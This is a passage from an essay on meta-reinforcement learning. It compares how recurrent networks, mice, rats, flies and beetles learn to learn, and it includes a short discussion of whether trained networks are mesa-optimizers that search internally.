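2. The dopamine error slowly adjusts the network's connections by model-free learning.
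3. The animal faces a series of related tasks.

When all three hold, the slow process creates a second learning procedure in the network's activity. If the left lever is better in half of the tasks and the right lever is better in the other half, a lasting preference for the left doesn't increase reward overall. But connections that make the network repeat a choice that was just rewarded are useful in every task, so the slow process keeps strengthening them.

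In the simulations, weight updates take the place of dopamine, and each episode is a new task. Wang and colleagues trained a network on two-armed bandits, then froze its weights and gave it new bandits. It tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for the problem. When the two reward probabilities in the training bandits always added up to one, the same outer loop produced a different inner loop, which found the better arm sooner because a failure on one arm was evidence for the other.

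### A bandit that changes partway through

In those bandits, the reward probabilities stay the same for a whole episode. Wang and colleagues also simulated an experiment by Behrens and colleagues in which the probabilities change. During a stable stretch of 100 trials, one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. During a volatile stretch, the probabilities were 80% and 20%, and they switched between the arms every 25 trials.

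How quickly a learner should revise its estimates depends on the stretch it is in. A simple rule for revising an estimate is

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (reward − old estimate)

where *α* is the learning rate. Suppose an arm's chance of reward drops from 80% to 20%, and every trial gives information about it. After *n* trials, the estimate is on average 0.2 + 0.6(1 − *α*)ⁿ. It takes seven trials to fall below one half if *α* is 0.1, but only two if *α* is 0.4. Seven trials is more than a quarter of the time before the next swap. In a stable stretch, however, a high learning rate is harmful, because a few unlucky trials can drive the learner to the worse arm. Behrens and colleagues found that people learned faster in volatile periods than in stable ones.

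After training on 40,000 episodes of 200 choices each, the network did the same with its weights frozen. The activity of 18 of its 48 units (about 37%) changed with the volatility of the bandit.

The network's weights were frozen during the test, so all the adjustment must have come from its activity. Wang and colleagues point out that the learning rates they inferred from the network's choices were orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 used to train its weights. This is weaker evidence, because one rate scales changes to an estimate of reward and the other scales changes to connection strengths, so their ratio doesn't show how much faster one process is than the other.

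Unlike most of the others, this simulation includes change between resets. But the outer loop had prepared the network for this, because the training episodes also switched between stable and volatile stretches. The researchers had designed those episodes to make adjusting the learning rate more valuable, although a less favourable design gave similar results. The experiment therefore shows that the network learned to handle a kind of change that was common in training, but not how it would have handled an unfamiliar kind.

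### Two buses and two bakeries

The simulation most relevant to planning uses the *two-step task*. Neuroscientists designed this task to distinguish model-free choices from *model-based* ones, which rely on predicting where each action leads.

Suppose a woman takes either the red bus or the blue bus to buy bread every morning. The red bus normally goes to a bakery at the harbour and the blue bus to one at the station, but each has a 20% chance of being diverted to the other bakery. At any given time, one bakery has bread on 90% of days and the other on 10%, and each morning there is a 2.5% chance that they have swapped roles. Wang and colleagues used these probabilities, with abstract actions and places instead of buses and bakeries.

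One day the red bus is diverted to the station, and she finds bread there. A model-free learner becomes more likely to take the red bus again because it led to bread, while a model-based learner becomes more likely to take the blue bus because it usually goes to the station. If she had no idea beforehand which bakery was better, the blue bus gives her about a 68% chance of bread the next day and the red bus about 32%. Researchers can therefore use people's choices after a rare diversion to tell which kind of learner they are.

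Wang and colleagues trained eight networks, which differed only in their random starting conditions, on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. With their weights frozen, the networks made the choices expected of a model-based learner, even though the outer loop was model-free. The researchers also compared one network's prediction errors with those of a hand-built planner. The planner's errors explained 89% of the variation in the network's errors, and the part unique to model-free errors explained almost none. People in the original brain-imaging study showed a mixture of both patterns, so the network was more purely model-based than they were.

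### Harlow's monkeys

The psychologist Harry Harlow described the original case of learning to learn in 1949. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a food reward. The objects changed sides at random, but the food stayed with the same object. After six trials, Harlow replaced both objects with new ones. At first, the monkeys took many trials to settle on the right object. After a few hundred pairs, they guessed on the first trial and were correct from the second trial on. This is the best possible performance, an average of 11 correct choices in 12.

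Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with pictures on a simulated screen. The network had to look at a cross and then at one of two pictures, and was rewarded if it chose the right one. The researchers tested it on pictures it had never seen in training. Successful networks matched the monkeys' final performance, choosing at random on the first trial and almost always correctly after that.

But only 14 of the 50 networks reached top performance, though all 50 had the same design and training and differed only in their random starting conditions. The published learning curve averages those 14, so it shows how learning to learn develops in networks that succeed, but not how reliably training produces it. Most networks fell short even though learning was clearly worthwhile, whereas in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit experiments chance decided the outcome only where learning was barely worthwhile.

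The successful networks also needed much more practice than the monkeys. They typically took 3,413 episodes to rise above chance and another 4,875 to reach their best performance, with 32 copies of the task running in parallel. The comparison is unfair to the networks in one respect, because a monkey in Harlow's laboratory could already see, direct its gaze and tell objects apart, while the networks spent much of their early training scoring nothing as they learned to process images and keep facing the screen.

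### Which life the simulations represent

In the theory, a training run corresponds to a stretch of one animal's life, and an episode to one task during that stretch. When a six-trial task ended, Harlow's monkey kept the connections that dopamine had shaped, and only its memory of the last two objects stopped being useful. Anyone who cites the paper in an argument about evolution has to change what each part of the simulation stands for.

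| Part of the simulation | In the theory of the brain | In an argument about evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | Dopamine adjusts connections | Natural selection changes genomes |
| Training run | A stretch of one animal's life | Many generations |
| Episode | One task | One life |
| Memory state | Activity in the prefrontal cortex | Everything the individual learns |
| Reset | A new task begins | Death |
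| Differences between episodes | Variation within a life | Variation between lives |

The last row matters most for the argument from animals. A new pair of objects every six trials is variability within a monkey's lifetime, but after the relabelling, the same training data vary only between lifetimes. The paper can therefore appear to support either version of the claim about variability. Without the labels, a network learned to learn when its tasks differed from one reset to the next and followed the same rules in between, which is close to Stephens's rule.

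Some parts of the simulation fit evolution better than they fit the brain. The network's weights stayed fixed during a task, as a genome does throughout an animal's life, whereas a monkey's connections keep changing while it works. The researchers froze the weights only to show that activity was enough for learning. But if the weights correspond to the genome, the changing connections in a living brain belong to the inner loop, and the simulated network has nothing like them during an episode. The outer loop also fits evolution less well, because its weight updates used rewards and predictions from many points within an episode and so could reinforce individual choices.

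Relabelling also loses the support of the animal data. The similarities between the networks and recordings from monkeys are evidence about dopamine and the prefrontal cortex, not about natural selection. In another simulation, Wang and colleagues gave a network the dopamine-like error as an input and altered that input during the test. The network's preferences shifted much as rats' do when researchers block or trigger dopamine, even though its weights could not change. This supports the idea that dopamine feeds a fast learning process in the brain, but the finding has no obvious evolutionary counterpart.

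Even within the theory of the brain, a training run corresponds to more than a stretch of an animal's life, because the networks in the Harlow simulation had to learn to process visual input before they could learn how to learn.

### Whether the networks search

An online summary of the paper presented its results as tentative evidence that mesa-optimizers arise readily. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that anyone familiar with the basic theory of reinforcement learning would have predicted the results. A network playing a new bandit cannot see which arm is better, so it can do well only if its choices depend on earlier rewards. Reinforcement learning usually finds a good strategy for a problem this simple. A trained network will therefore adapt to each bandit whether or not it searches internally, so its adaptation is almost no evidence of search.

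Shah did not mind calling this a learning algorithm but objected to treating it as news about mesa-optimizers. Hubinger agreed that the paper was not evidence about the internal structure of networks, although *Risks from Learned Optimization* had listed this line of research among the closest to producing mesa-optimizers. Vaniver, another participant, drew a related distinction between a network that works out which of many familiar situations it is in and one that acquires a new ability. The bandit networks do the first. Harlow's task is less clear-cut, because the network applies a familiar rule to new pictures.

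Another critic suggested that a network could solve Harlow's task with a crude rule, such as usually choosing the picture that had recently brought the most reward and occasionally choosing at random. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that such a rule falls short of the best performance on bandits and would need only one neuron to track the winning arm. Researchers in the field usually argue that the network's activity instead approximates Bayesian inference by tracking *sufficient statistics*, the few numbers that contain everything useful in a long history.

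With one arm of a bandit, for example, the sufficient statistics are the number of pulls, *n*, and the number of rewards, *w*. If every chance of reward was equally likely at the start, the best estimate of the arm's chance is

(*w* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After seven rewards in ten pulls, the estimated chance of a reward on the next pull is 8/12, or about 67%. Ten pulls can produce 1,024 different sequences of rewards and failures, but only 11 different totals. The order doesn't affect the estimate, so a network needs to keep only the totals.

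Branwen's answer makes the learning more impressive but does not answer Shah, because a network can track totals perfectly without ever simulating a future action. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, which Botvinick and Wang co-wrote, builds a research programme on the finding, by Mikulik and others, that meta-learning can produce ideal Bayesian learners of this kind. A reviewer of Mikulik's paper, in comments published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020), pointed out that even when a learner has the sufficient statistics, getting from them to a good decision may be hard. It is hard in chess and Go, even though the whole board is visible, which is why programs for those games look ahead. The reviewer thought that success on two-armed bandits after 100 million trials was not evidence that the method would work on such problems.

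The summary's author replied to Shah that people's prefrontal cortex probably does search, so if the theory of how it develops is right, larger networks trained in a similar way may also come to search. This assumes that the cortex learns to search during life, through dopamine, rather than inheriting most of that ability. The simulations can't settle whether that is true, because they leave out evolution. The author also replied that the two-step task was designed specifically to detect looking ahead.

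### Habits that look like plans

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already shown that a habit can look like planning in the two-step task. They simulated a version much like the one Wang and colleagues later used. Common transitions occurred 80% of the time, and one of two places was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the two swapping from time to time.

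In the bakery example, one such habit consists of four fixed responses. After finding bread at the harbour, the woman takes the red bus the next day, and after finding none there, she takes the blue one. After finding bread at the station, she takes the blue bus, and after finding none there, she takes the red one. She doesn't need to know where either bus goes. Akam and colleagues call this strategy "reward-as-cue". After a trip on the red bus, the strategy leads to the same choices as planning.

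| What happened after she took the red bus | A model-free learner leans towards | A planner leans towards | The four-response habit leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, bread | Red | Red | Red |
| Harbour, no bread | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Station, bread | Red | Blue | Blue |
| Station, no bread | Blue | Red | Red |

An analysis of several days can reveal this habit, because it depends only on the most recent day, while a planner also considers earlier days. Wang and colleagues looked several trials back, and the pattern they found ruled out one model-free explanation.

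But that kind of analysis doesn't reveal the second strategy that Akam and colleagues simulated. A "latent-state" learner combines evidence from many days to estimate which bakery is currently the good one. It then follows a fixed habit of taking the red bus if the good bakery is probably at the harbour and the blue bus if it is probably at the station. Its choices looked very similar to a planner's, and the influence of past trials faded gradually in both. It was also rewarded about as often as the planner, which in this version was rewarded on 64.9% of trials. An ordinary model-free learner was rewarded on 59.4%, and a player who always knew which bakery was better would have been rewarded on 68%.

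The match between prediction errors does not distinguish the two strategies either. The planner in Wang and colleagues' comparison also estimated which of the two places was currently the good one. A network that made the same estimate, and had learned from experience how often each choice is rewarded in each case, would predict the same rewards and make nearly the same prediction errors. It would not need to predict, when choosing, where an action leads.

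Akam and colleagues doubted that such habits explain most of the human results, because people usually do only about 200 trials and know the structure of the task in advance. They were more concerned about animals, which train for much longer. Wang and colleagues trained each network for a million trials on a task in which the links between actions and places never changed. Under those conditions, a habit based on an inferred state is at least as plausible an explanation as planning.

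Akam and colleagues could distinguish a latent-state learner from a planner by fitting both models to a learner's choices, but they had 100,000 simulated trials and knew the exact form of each strategy. They also suggested changing the task so that the links between actions and places sometimes reverse. In the bakery example, the red bus would sometimes start going mainly to the station. A planner could adapt by updating its map, but the simple habit would fail.

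That test is probably less decisive for a network than for an animal. Two possible bus maps and two possible good bakeries make only four combinations, each with one correct bus, and a network could learn all four responses over a million trials. A stronger test would have too many combinations for training to cover, or would examine the network's internal activity, as Bush and colleagues did with Sokoban.

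### Networks that learn when to think

The network in the two-step task had to act immediately at every step. Jensen and colleagues kept the recurrent network and its slow training but built in the option of simulating moves before acting, so their network had to learn only when to use that option.

In each bout of imagination, called a *rollout*, the network samples a possible move, and a model of the maze, which the network learns during training, predicts where that move would lead. This repeats from the imagined position until the network imagines reaching the goal or has imagined eight moves. The network then receives the imagined route, and whether it reached the goal, as a new input. A successful route becomes more likely to influence the network's next real moves, and an unsuccessful one less likely. The weights stay the same throughout, so rollouts change the network's behaviour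 only through its activity.

A single rollout tests one route, so the network compares options only if it evaluates the result against other moves or simulates several routes. Time limits how often it should run rollouts. A rollout takes less than a third as long as a real step, so it is worthwhile if it saves more than 0.3 steps on average. It is more likely to save that much far from the goal, where a wrong turn can waste many steps, than next to it.

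Ninety-four people who played the same game online thought for longer when far from the goal and before the first move from a new starting point. Five trained networks showed a similar pattern, and people generally thought for longer at the points where a network was more likely to run a rollout. Jensen and colleagues also found that the rollouts resembled "replays" in rats, in which brain cells that represent places fire in sequence as if the rat were moving along a path.

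The networks needed far more practice than the people. Each network trained on 8 million episodes of 20 seconds, which would take about five years without a break. The people played 40 episodes, or about 13 minutes, and could solve the task from the start because they had read the instructions. Jensen and colleagues suggest that this may be a different type of meta-learning.

The mazes varied so much that stored routes were almost useless. There were about 270 million possible arrangements, so training could include at most 3% of them. If a life ends at the reset, almost every life took place in a new maze, so planning was worthwhile even though the layout never changed within a life.

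Other networks have acquired something like thinking time without a built-in option to imagine moves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that giving a trained network extra rounds of computation before its first move helped more on puzzles with longer solutions. In some puzzles, putting the first box in an obvious place made it impossible to finish, and six extra rounds prevented this mistake. The network normally took more than six steps to push its first box, so the extra rounds probably let it form a more complete solution rather than only delaying a hasty push.

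Most of the improvement in planning appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The researchers speculate that the network then got better at judging when to think on puzzles of medium difficulty. If so, ordinary training taught it both how to plan and when to plan, whereas Jensen and colleagues' networks had to learn only when. That extra computation helped the network is also better evidence of planning than success on a bandit task, because a network that looked up stored responses would gain little from more time.

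However, extra thinking can help without planning. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) analyses agents that can choose thinking as an action, as in Jensen and colleagues' mazes. In this more abstract account, a thought only has to improve what the agent does next, and need not predict the future or search through options. Model-free training can still teach the agent when to stop thinking, because that choice affects its total reward. An agent that pauses before a difficult decision may therefore be planning or refining its response in some other way.

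## Experiments on animals: two speeds of learning within one life

If the meta-RL theory of the prefrontal cortex is right, "within a lifetime" covers at least two timescales, one for slow changes in the connections between neurons and one for fast changes in their activity. Anyone who uses the phrase in an argument therefore has to specify which timescale they mean. The simulations showed that learning on both timescales can work, and experiments on mice and rats have since tested whether brains learn this way.

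### A task that mice learn twice

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, gave thirsty mice a choice between a left and a right water spout. On every trial, the better spout had a 60% chance of receiving a drop and the worse one 10%, or 52.5% and 17.5% in harder stretches. The better spout switched sides every 60 to 80 trials, roughly every ten minutes, without any signal.

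The mice learned at two speeds. Within a session, they shifted towards the side that had recently given rewards. Over weeks of daily sessions, they became better at this, because recent rewards gained more influence over their choices and they weighed those rewards more consistently. Harlow's monkeys had learned to learn in the same sense.

For comparison, the researchers trained recurrent networks on the same task and updated the weights only after each session of 500 trials. They write that they chose this schedule because a network whose weights changed after every trial would follow the rewards through the weight updates. This claim agrees with Hubinger's argument about timing and goes against Mikulik's suspicion that such a network would still learn to learn, but it was a reason for the design, not an experimental result.

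The networks also learned to alternate between the spouts, while the mice mostly stayed with the side that had the higher chance on each trial. The same task therefore produced somewhat different inner loops in mice and networks. Alternating helps because a drop stayed at its spout until the mouse collected it, so a spout became more likely to hold one the longer it went unvisited. After eight visits in a row to the 60% spout, the chance of a drop at the 10% spout is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%, so a brief switch is worthwhile.

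### Blocking the slow process

To test whether the slow improvement depends on changing connections, Hattori and colleagues gave mice a protein that, under blue light, blocks an enzyme needed to strengthen connections between neurons. This prevents new strengthening but leaves existing connections intact. They targeted the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. Five mice with the protein and five littermates without it received the light for three seconds after every choice, through 30 daily sessions.

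During the first five days, the groups did not differ detectably. From the sixth day on, the mice with blocked plasticity chose the better side less often than their littermates, and recent rewards influenced them less. They still improved later, so the block delayed the slow learning but did not abolish it. Plasticity elsewhere in the brain, or plasticity that the light failed to stop, could explain the remaining improvement.

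The article's text gives P values for these differences (0.00002 for days 6 to 20 and 0.000005 for days 21 to 30, for choices of the better side), but only the graphs show how large the differences are. Such small P values from ten animals call for caution. The article describes its statistical model in two incompatible ways, one of which treats repeated sessions from the same mouse as independent evidence. The researchers also excluded animals that failed to learn because of illness or lost motivation, so the study is better evidence of how learning to learn develops than of how reliably it develops.

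Blocking plasticity did not detectably affect the fast process. Another five mice trained normally for at least 17 days, until their behaviour was stable, and then received the light on ten of the next twenty days. Their performance and their use of recent rewards did not detectably change. They kept following the better side as it moved, apparently without the kind of strengthening that had helped them learn to follow it.

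Silencing the same region did disrupt the fast process. In six expert mice, the researchers switched off most orbitofrontal activity before about 13% of choices. On those trials, the influence of past rewards largely disappeared, and each mouse fell back on its usual preference for one side. That influence mostly returned on the next trials. Light alone had no such effect in five control mice.

Together, the two manipulations support the theory's central prediction, that one region can learn slowly through its connections and quickly through its activity. The evidence for fast learning through activity is weaker, because a null result in five mice could miss a small effect, and the block spares some forms of plasticity, including brief changes in how much signalling chemical a neuron releases. Researchers also disagree about what this region contributes. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022)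 state their conclusion in their title, *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*. But in Hattori and colleagues' mice, silencing the region only in the two seconds or so before a choice weakened the influence of past rewards, which suggests that the region matters for choosing too.

### What a reward does to the next choice

Another part of the theory is that dopamine drives the slow changes. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, examined dopamine in a two-step task like the one with two buses and two bakeries. Mice chose left or right instead of choosing a bus, and two water ports replaced the bakeries.

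After a reward, the mice favoured whichever side usually led to the port where they had received it. Both a planner and a latent-state learner would do this. Even with 181,323 trials from 18 mice, the researchers could not tell from choices alone which strategy the mice were using.

Dopamine recordings helped distinguish a simple planner from a latent-state learner. A simple planner learns the value of each port separately, so a reward at one port doesn't change its estimate of the other. A latent-state learner treats a reward at one port as evidence that the other is currently the bad one. The mice's dopamine matched the second pattern: after a reward at one port, the response to arriving at the other port on the next trial was lower. This rules out a planner that values the ports separately, but not one that also takes account of the link between them. It does show that the doubt about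 planning in Wang and colleagues' simulated networks also applies to real animals.

The researchers then used light to activate dopamine neurons in seven mice on a quarter of trials. Activation just after the first choice made the mice somewhat more likely to repeat it. Activation when the mouse learned whether it would get water, which was when the natural dopamine response was largest, had no detectable effect on the next choice. In a regression where zero means no influence, real rewards had a coefficient of 0.507 in the recorded mice, and the corresponding coefficient for artificial dopamine was −0.011. The data were about 21 times as likely if the activation had no effect as if it acted like a reward.

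Suppressing dopamine neurons in seven other mice gave a similar null result, with odds of about 16 to 1. The mice's behavior showed that the light worked in both groups. Mice poked a port to obtain the activation and, in a separate test, avoided choices that the researchers paired with suppression.

Part of this fits the meta-RL theory well. In that theory, once slow learning has shaped a network, a reward can change the next choice by changing the network's activity, so a burst of dopamine on one trial need not affect that choice. But the mouse results give little support to Wang and colleagues' further suggestion that dopamine provides input to the fast process, at least when the outcome arrives.

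Blanco-Pozo and colleagues propose a model that divides the learning differently. A recurrent network representing the cortex learns to predict the next observation. A second network, representing the deeper structures called the basal ganglia, uses dopamine-like errors to learn which action suits each state. With their weights frozen, the two networks reproduced the main features of the mice's choices. The model also explains the missing effect. Extra dopamine at the outcome strengthens the action just taken, which was entering the reward port, and this doesn't help the mouse choose between left and right.

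In this model, the cortex learns from prediction, as a language model does, whereas in the theory of Wang and colleagues it learns from reward errors. Neither experiment shows which is right, because Hattori and colleagues blocked plasticity without manipulating dopamine, and Blanco-Pozo and colleagues manipulated dopamine only in highly trained mice. In a 2025 study, *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, mice that first spent ten days running through a virtual corridor without rewards later learned a rewarded task there faster than mice without that experience. This makes it less plausible that reward alone drives the slow learning process.

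### Rules that take days to learn

In the mouse tasks, the slow process made the animals better at using rewards, but in an experiment with rats it reversed what a reward meant. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026), Sun, Comrie and colleagues let four rats search for food in a maze with three patches, each with two feeding ports. At first, each port's chance of reward stayed the same for 60 trials at a time. The researchers then introduced a rule under which a patch was depleted while the rat stayed in it and recovered while the rat was elsewhere.

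On the first day of the new rule, the rats tended to stay in a patch until the food ran out. By days five to seven, they often left the rich patch right after a reward, briefly visited a poorer one and went back, even if they had just found food in the poorer patch. Each rat completed about 9,500 trials in this phase.

Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex changed too. The researchers trained a decoder to estimate from this activity how attractive it was to leave the current patch. Early on, a reward lowered the estimate. Later, the estimate rose after the first visit to a new patch even when that visit brought food. In three of the four rats, activity also began to reset when the rat entered a patch, as if the patch had recovered, before the rat found out whether it would be fed. Sun and colleagues did not manipulate neural connections, so their results show that the fast process changed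 over days but not what caused the change.

Some of what an animal learns at the slower speed also outlasts the task. In *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex facilitates learning* (2026), Maor, Atwell and colleagues trained five rats to respond to an odour only if it differed from the previous one. This took nine or ten sessions with the first eight odours. With eight new odours, the rats reached 80% correct within a single session. When the researchers then changed the rule so that four particular odours earned a reward regardless of the previous odour, the rats for a while made errors that followed the old rule.

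About 5% of the recorded orbitofrontal neurons kept distinguishing trials by the old rule long after the rats' behaviour had changed. A stronger trace of the old rule was associated with faster learning of the new one, and when the researchers suppressed the region while rats learned the first rule, those rats later had more trouble with the second. A simulated network's memory state resets completely between episodes, whereas these rats retained some information from the earlier task, which seems to have helped them learn the next one.

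Rats may also learn a rule through something closer to a search. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* (2025) reports that rats and people test one possible rule after another, rather than learning the right action separately for each combination of cues. But they test a rule by acting on it, which is closer to trial and error than to planning.

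### Breeding animals to learn

Every animal in these experiments inherited its brain from ancestors whose environments nobody controlled, so the experiments can show how a mouse learns but not what natural selection favoured in its ancestors. Dunlap and colleagues point out that comparisons between existing species have the same weakness, because they rest on assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable. Researchers can avoid this problem by breeding animals for many generations in conditions they control.

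Dunlap and Stephens (2009) took this approach with fruit flies, which breed quickly and can learn to avoid a bitter taste, in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*. The flies could evolve learning or an unlearned preference. Stephens's 1991 model predicts learning only where the best choice differs between generations but stays predictable within a generation.

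The review *Origins of Knowledge* (2015) credits Dunlap and Stephens's fly experiments with showing that the environment shapes learning mechanisms. In one experiment, they paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or an odour for dozens of generations. The populations' learning abilities came to reflect how reliable those associations had been during their evolution. Selection therefore affected what the flies learned easily as well as how well they learned in general. The laboratory's account, Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, adds that the evolved populations died out during the pandemic shutdown, so nobody can test whether those flies had gained anything beyond better associations.

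Breeding animals for learning does not always improve their learning. A 2025 study, *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, selected flies for their performance in a maze with odours. Their learning and memory did not change, but their climbing did. Earlier researchers had bred flies that learned faster and remembered longer, using a test in which flies learned to avoid laying eggs on food that had tasted bitter. Selection, the outer loop in these experiments, acts on whatever affects the score, which in a maze may include how an animal moves.

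It can also be hard to say whether a change happens within lives or between them, even when the experimenter controls it. Bond, Piertney and colleagues (2021), in *Plasticity is a locally adapted trait with consequences for ecological dynamics*, kept soil mites for 95 weeks on the same average amount of food, supplied steadily, in a 28-day cycle or at random. By the end, mites from both variable regimes adjusted their age at maturity to the food supply more than mites from the steady one. The experiment covered 13 to 30 generations, so a generation lasted about three to seven weeks. The food supply in the 28-day cycle therefore changed within the lives of some mites but mostly between lives for others. This adjustment was also a form of growth, which needs no learning.

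### When learning hides genes from selection

The fly experiments study learning as a product of selection, but learning can also alter selection. *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles* (Caddy, Muñoz-Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on seed beetles, which lay their eggs on beans. Larvae do badly in beans that already contain a competitor's eggs. Females had to cross a dish of infested beans to reach a patch of clean ones, and they made the trip five times.

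Before each trip, some females spent a minute with clean beans, a reliable sign that good beans were available. Others encountered heavily infested beans, which were misleading because the dish held better ones, and a third group encountered no beans. All three groups found the clean patch faster with practice, but the females given the reliable cue improved most and laid a larger share of their eggs there. The cue's reliability may not fully explain this difference, because clean beans could also have made females keener to search, and heavily infested beans could have made the lightly infested ones in the dish seem good by comparison.

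The researchers then compared inbred beetles, in which harmful gene variants show their effects, with outbred ones. Inbreeding reduced expected fitness by 64% when mothers had no cue and by 48% when they had the reliable one, so selection against the harmful variants was about a quarter weaker when mothers could learn well. The reduction was 60% with the misleading cue, but the difference between this and the 48% with the reliable cue fell just short of statistical significance.

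This experiment varied the cues within one generation, so no population evolved. Caddy and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate the long-term result. In the model, populations in predictable environments accumulate harmful variants that do little damage while learning works and a great deal when it fails. This is nearly the reverse of the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps selection find useful genes, but in both cases selection (the outer loop) acts only on what learning (the inner loop) has left uncorrected.

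### Several loops in one life

For an experienced mouse at the two spouts, three processes bear on the next lick, and each deals with a different kind of variation.

| Process | What it adjusts to in the spout task | Nearest counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Activity changes from one choice to the next | Which side is better at the moment | Learning within a context window, with fixed weights |
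| Connections change over days | How informative recent rewards are | Weight updates during training |
| Genes change over generations | Conditions that mice have met in the past, but not this task | Partly weight updates and partly the engineers' design |

Treating the mouse's life as a single unit merges the first two rows. The better side changed several times in a session, but for weeks the mouse could use recent rewards to tell which side was better. That regularity made it possible to learn from the changes within a session. The slow process could prepare the fast one only because the task kept the same structure from day to day. When Sun and colleagues changed that structure, the rats' existing way of learning from rewards worked poorly until the slow process adjusted.

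A context window and a training run therefore each match part of an animal's life. Of these animals, an expert mouse with blocked plasticity is the closest to a language model in ordinary use, since it can still adapt through its neural activity. But the block affected only one region for a limited time each day, and the rest of the mouse's brain could keep changing. A model with fixed weights has no comparable lasting change unless something outside the weights stores what it learns. A training run includes slow change, but if the whole run counts as one life, the comparison no longer distinguishes the preparatory process from the process it prepares.

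Dividing a life in this way makes the claim about variability more precise, but it doesn't connect it to planning. The flies and beetles learned simple associations and locations. The mice and rats adjusted to hidden changes in reward, which does not require planning. To test the full argument, researchers would have to breed animals under different patterns of change and then test whether their descendants compare the outcomes of possible actions before acting.

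## Experiments that vary what a network meets between weight updates

Breeding animals under controlled patterns of change takes years, but a small network can finish training in minutes. Ku and colleagues trained 819 networks for about half an hour each, varying how often the correct answers changed, how reliable the examples in the input were and how many answers there were to store. Experimenters in such a study decide exactly what stays the same from one reset to the next, so the results are directly relevant to the predictions for context windows and episodes. They are less relevant to the comparison between a lifetime and a training run, because nobody selected among the 819 networks to produce a next generation.

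### Clusters and rare items

Language models learn from examples in their context windows, although most of their training only requires them to predict the next word. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether the statistics of language could explain this ability. Rare words tend to come in clusters. Someone reading a history of medieval shipping may meet the word "cog", a type of ship, twenty times in an afternoon and then not again for years.

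The researchers reproduced this pattern with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A network saw eight drawings with their labels and then had to label a ninth. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight drawings showed the same character as the ninth. Another three showed a second character, so the network couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were random.

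Each character kept the same label throughout training, so in a bursty sequence the network could either copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. Two tests distinguished these strategies. One used characters absent from training, with new labels in every sequence, so only copying would work. The other used characters from training but left the ninth out of the context, so only recall would work.

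As the share of bursty sequences rose, the networks became better at learning from context and worse at recalling labels. With 90% of sequences bursty, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and rotating and flipping the drawings to make 12,800 characters strengthened it. Giving a character several possible labels also improved learning from context, as long as its label stayed the same within a sequence. More varied handwriting helped too, which surprised the researchers because it made the whole task harder. The variation hindered recalling labels more than copying them from context.

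In this experiment, the context window corresponds to an animal's lifetime. The networks learned within it, but they didn't need to plan, because they only had to find a match and copy its label.

By Stephens's rule, the networks should have stored the labels, since labels that never change between lives are ideal for hard-coding. But the rule doesn't account for how often the outer loop encounters each fact. There were thousands of characters, so each one came up rarely and gradient descent was slow to store its label, whereas a single copying strategy worked for all of them. A fact that rarely comes up can therefore be as hard to hard-code as one that changes. An animal's ancestors may have encountered a particular poisonous mushroom too rarely for selection to produce an instinct against it, even if it has been poisonous for a million years.

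Most of these networks either copied or recalled, but language models do both. Chan and colleagues found that one network could do both if some characters were much more common than others. They made the frequency of the *x*th most common character proportional to 1/*x*^α. With α = 1, which is close to the pattern in natural languages, the most common character appears 100 times as often as the hundredth. Networks trained on this distribution stored the labels of the most common characters and still learned new labels from context. With a much stronger skew, they lost the ability to learn from context.

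The type of network also mattered, since recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance at learning from context on these data. The recurrent networks in *RL²* and in the simulations of the prefrontal cortex did learn within an episode, but the correct answer in those experiments changed from one reset to the next, so storing it in the weights was useless. Recurrent networks may therefore need stronger pressure than transformers do to learn within a life.

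### How many tasks a learner needs

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how much variation between context windows is enough. They chose a problem whose ideal solutions they could calculate exactly. In its simplest form, each window contains points scattered around a straight line through the origin, and the network must predict the height of the next point. The task is the slope of the line, which stays the same within a window but differs between windows. The actual experiment used eight input numbers, each with its own slope, and up to 16 example points.

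During training, the slopes came from a fixed pool. One ideal strategy is to memorise the pool and work out which of its members fits the points. This memoriser's estimate is an average of the slopes *w*ᵢ in the pool,

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / Σᵢ *L*ᵢ, where *L*ᵢ = exp(−Σⱼ(*y*ⱼ − *w*ᵢ*x*ⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here *x*ⱼ and *y*ⱼ are the position and height of each point, and σ² is the variance of the scatter around the line. A slope that fits the points badly gets almost no weight. The other strategy treats every slope as possible, with those near zero more likely. Its estimate is

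Σⱼ *x*ⱼ*y*ⱼ / (Σⱼ *x*ⱼ² + σ²)

Suppose the pool contains only the slopes 1 and 3, and a context window contains ten points from a new line with slope 1.8. The points are all at *x* = 1, their average height is 1.8, and σ² is 0.25. The memoriser gives odds of about nine million to one for a slope of 1 over a slope of 3, and further points from the line would raise those odds. The general learner estimates a slope of 18/10.25, or about 1.76.

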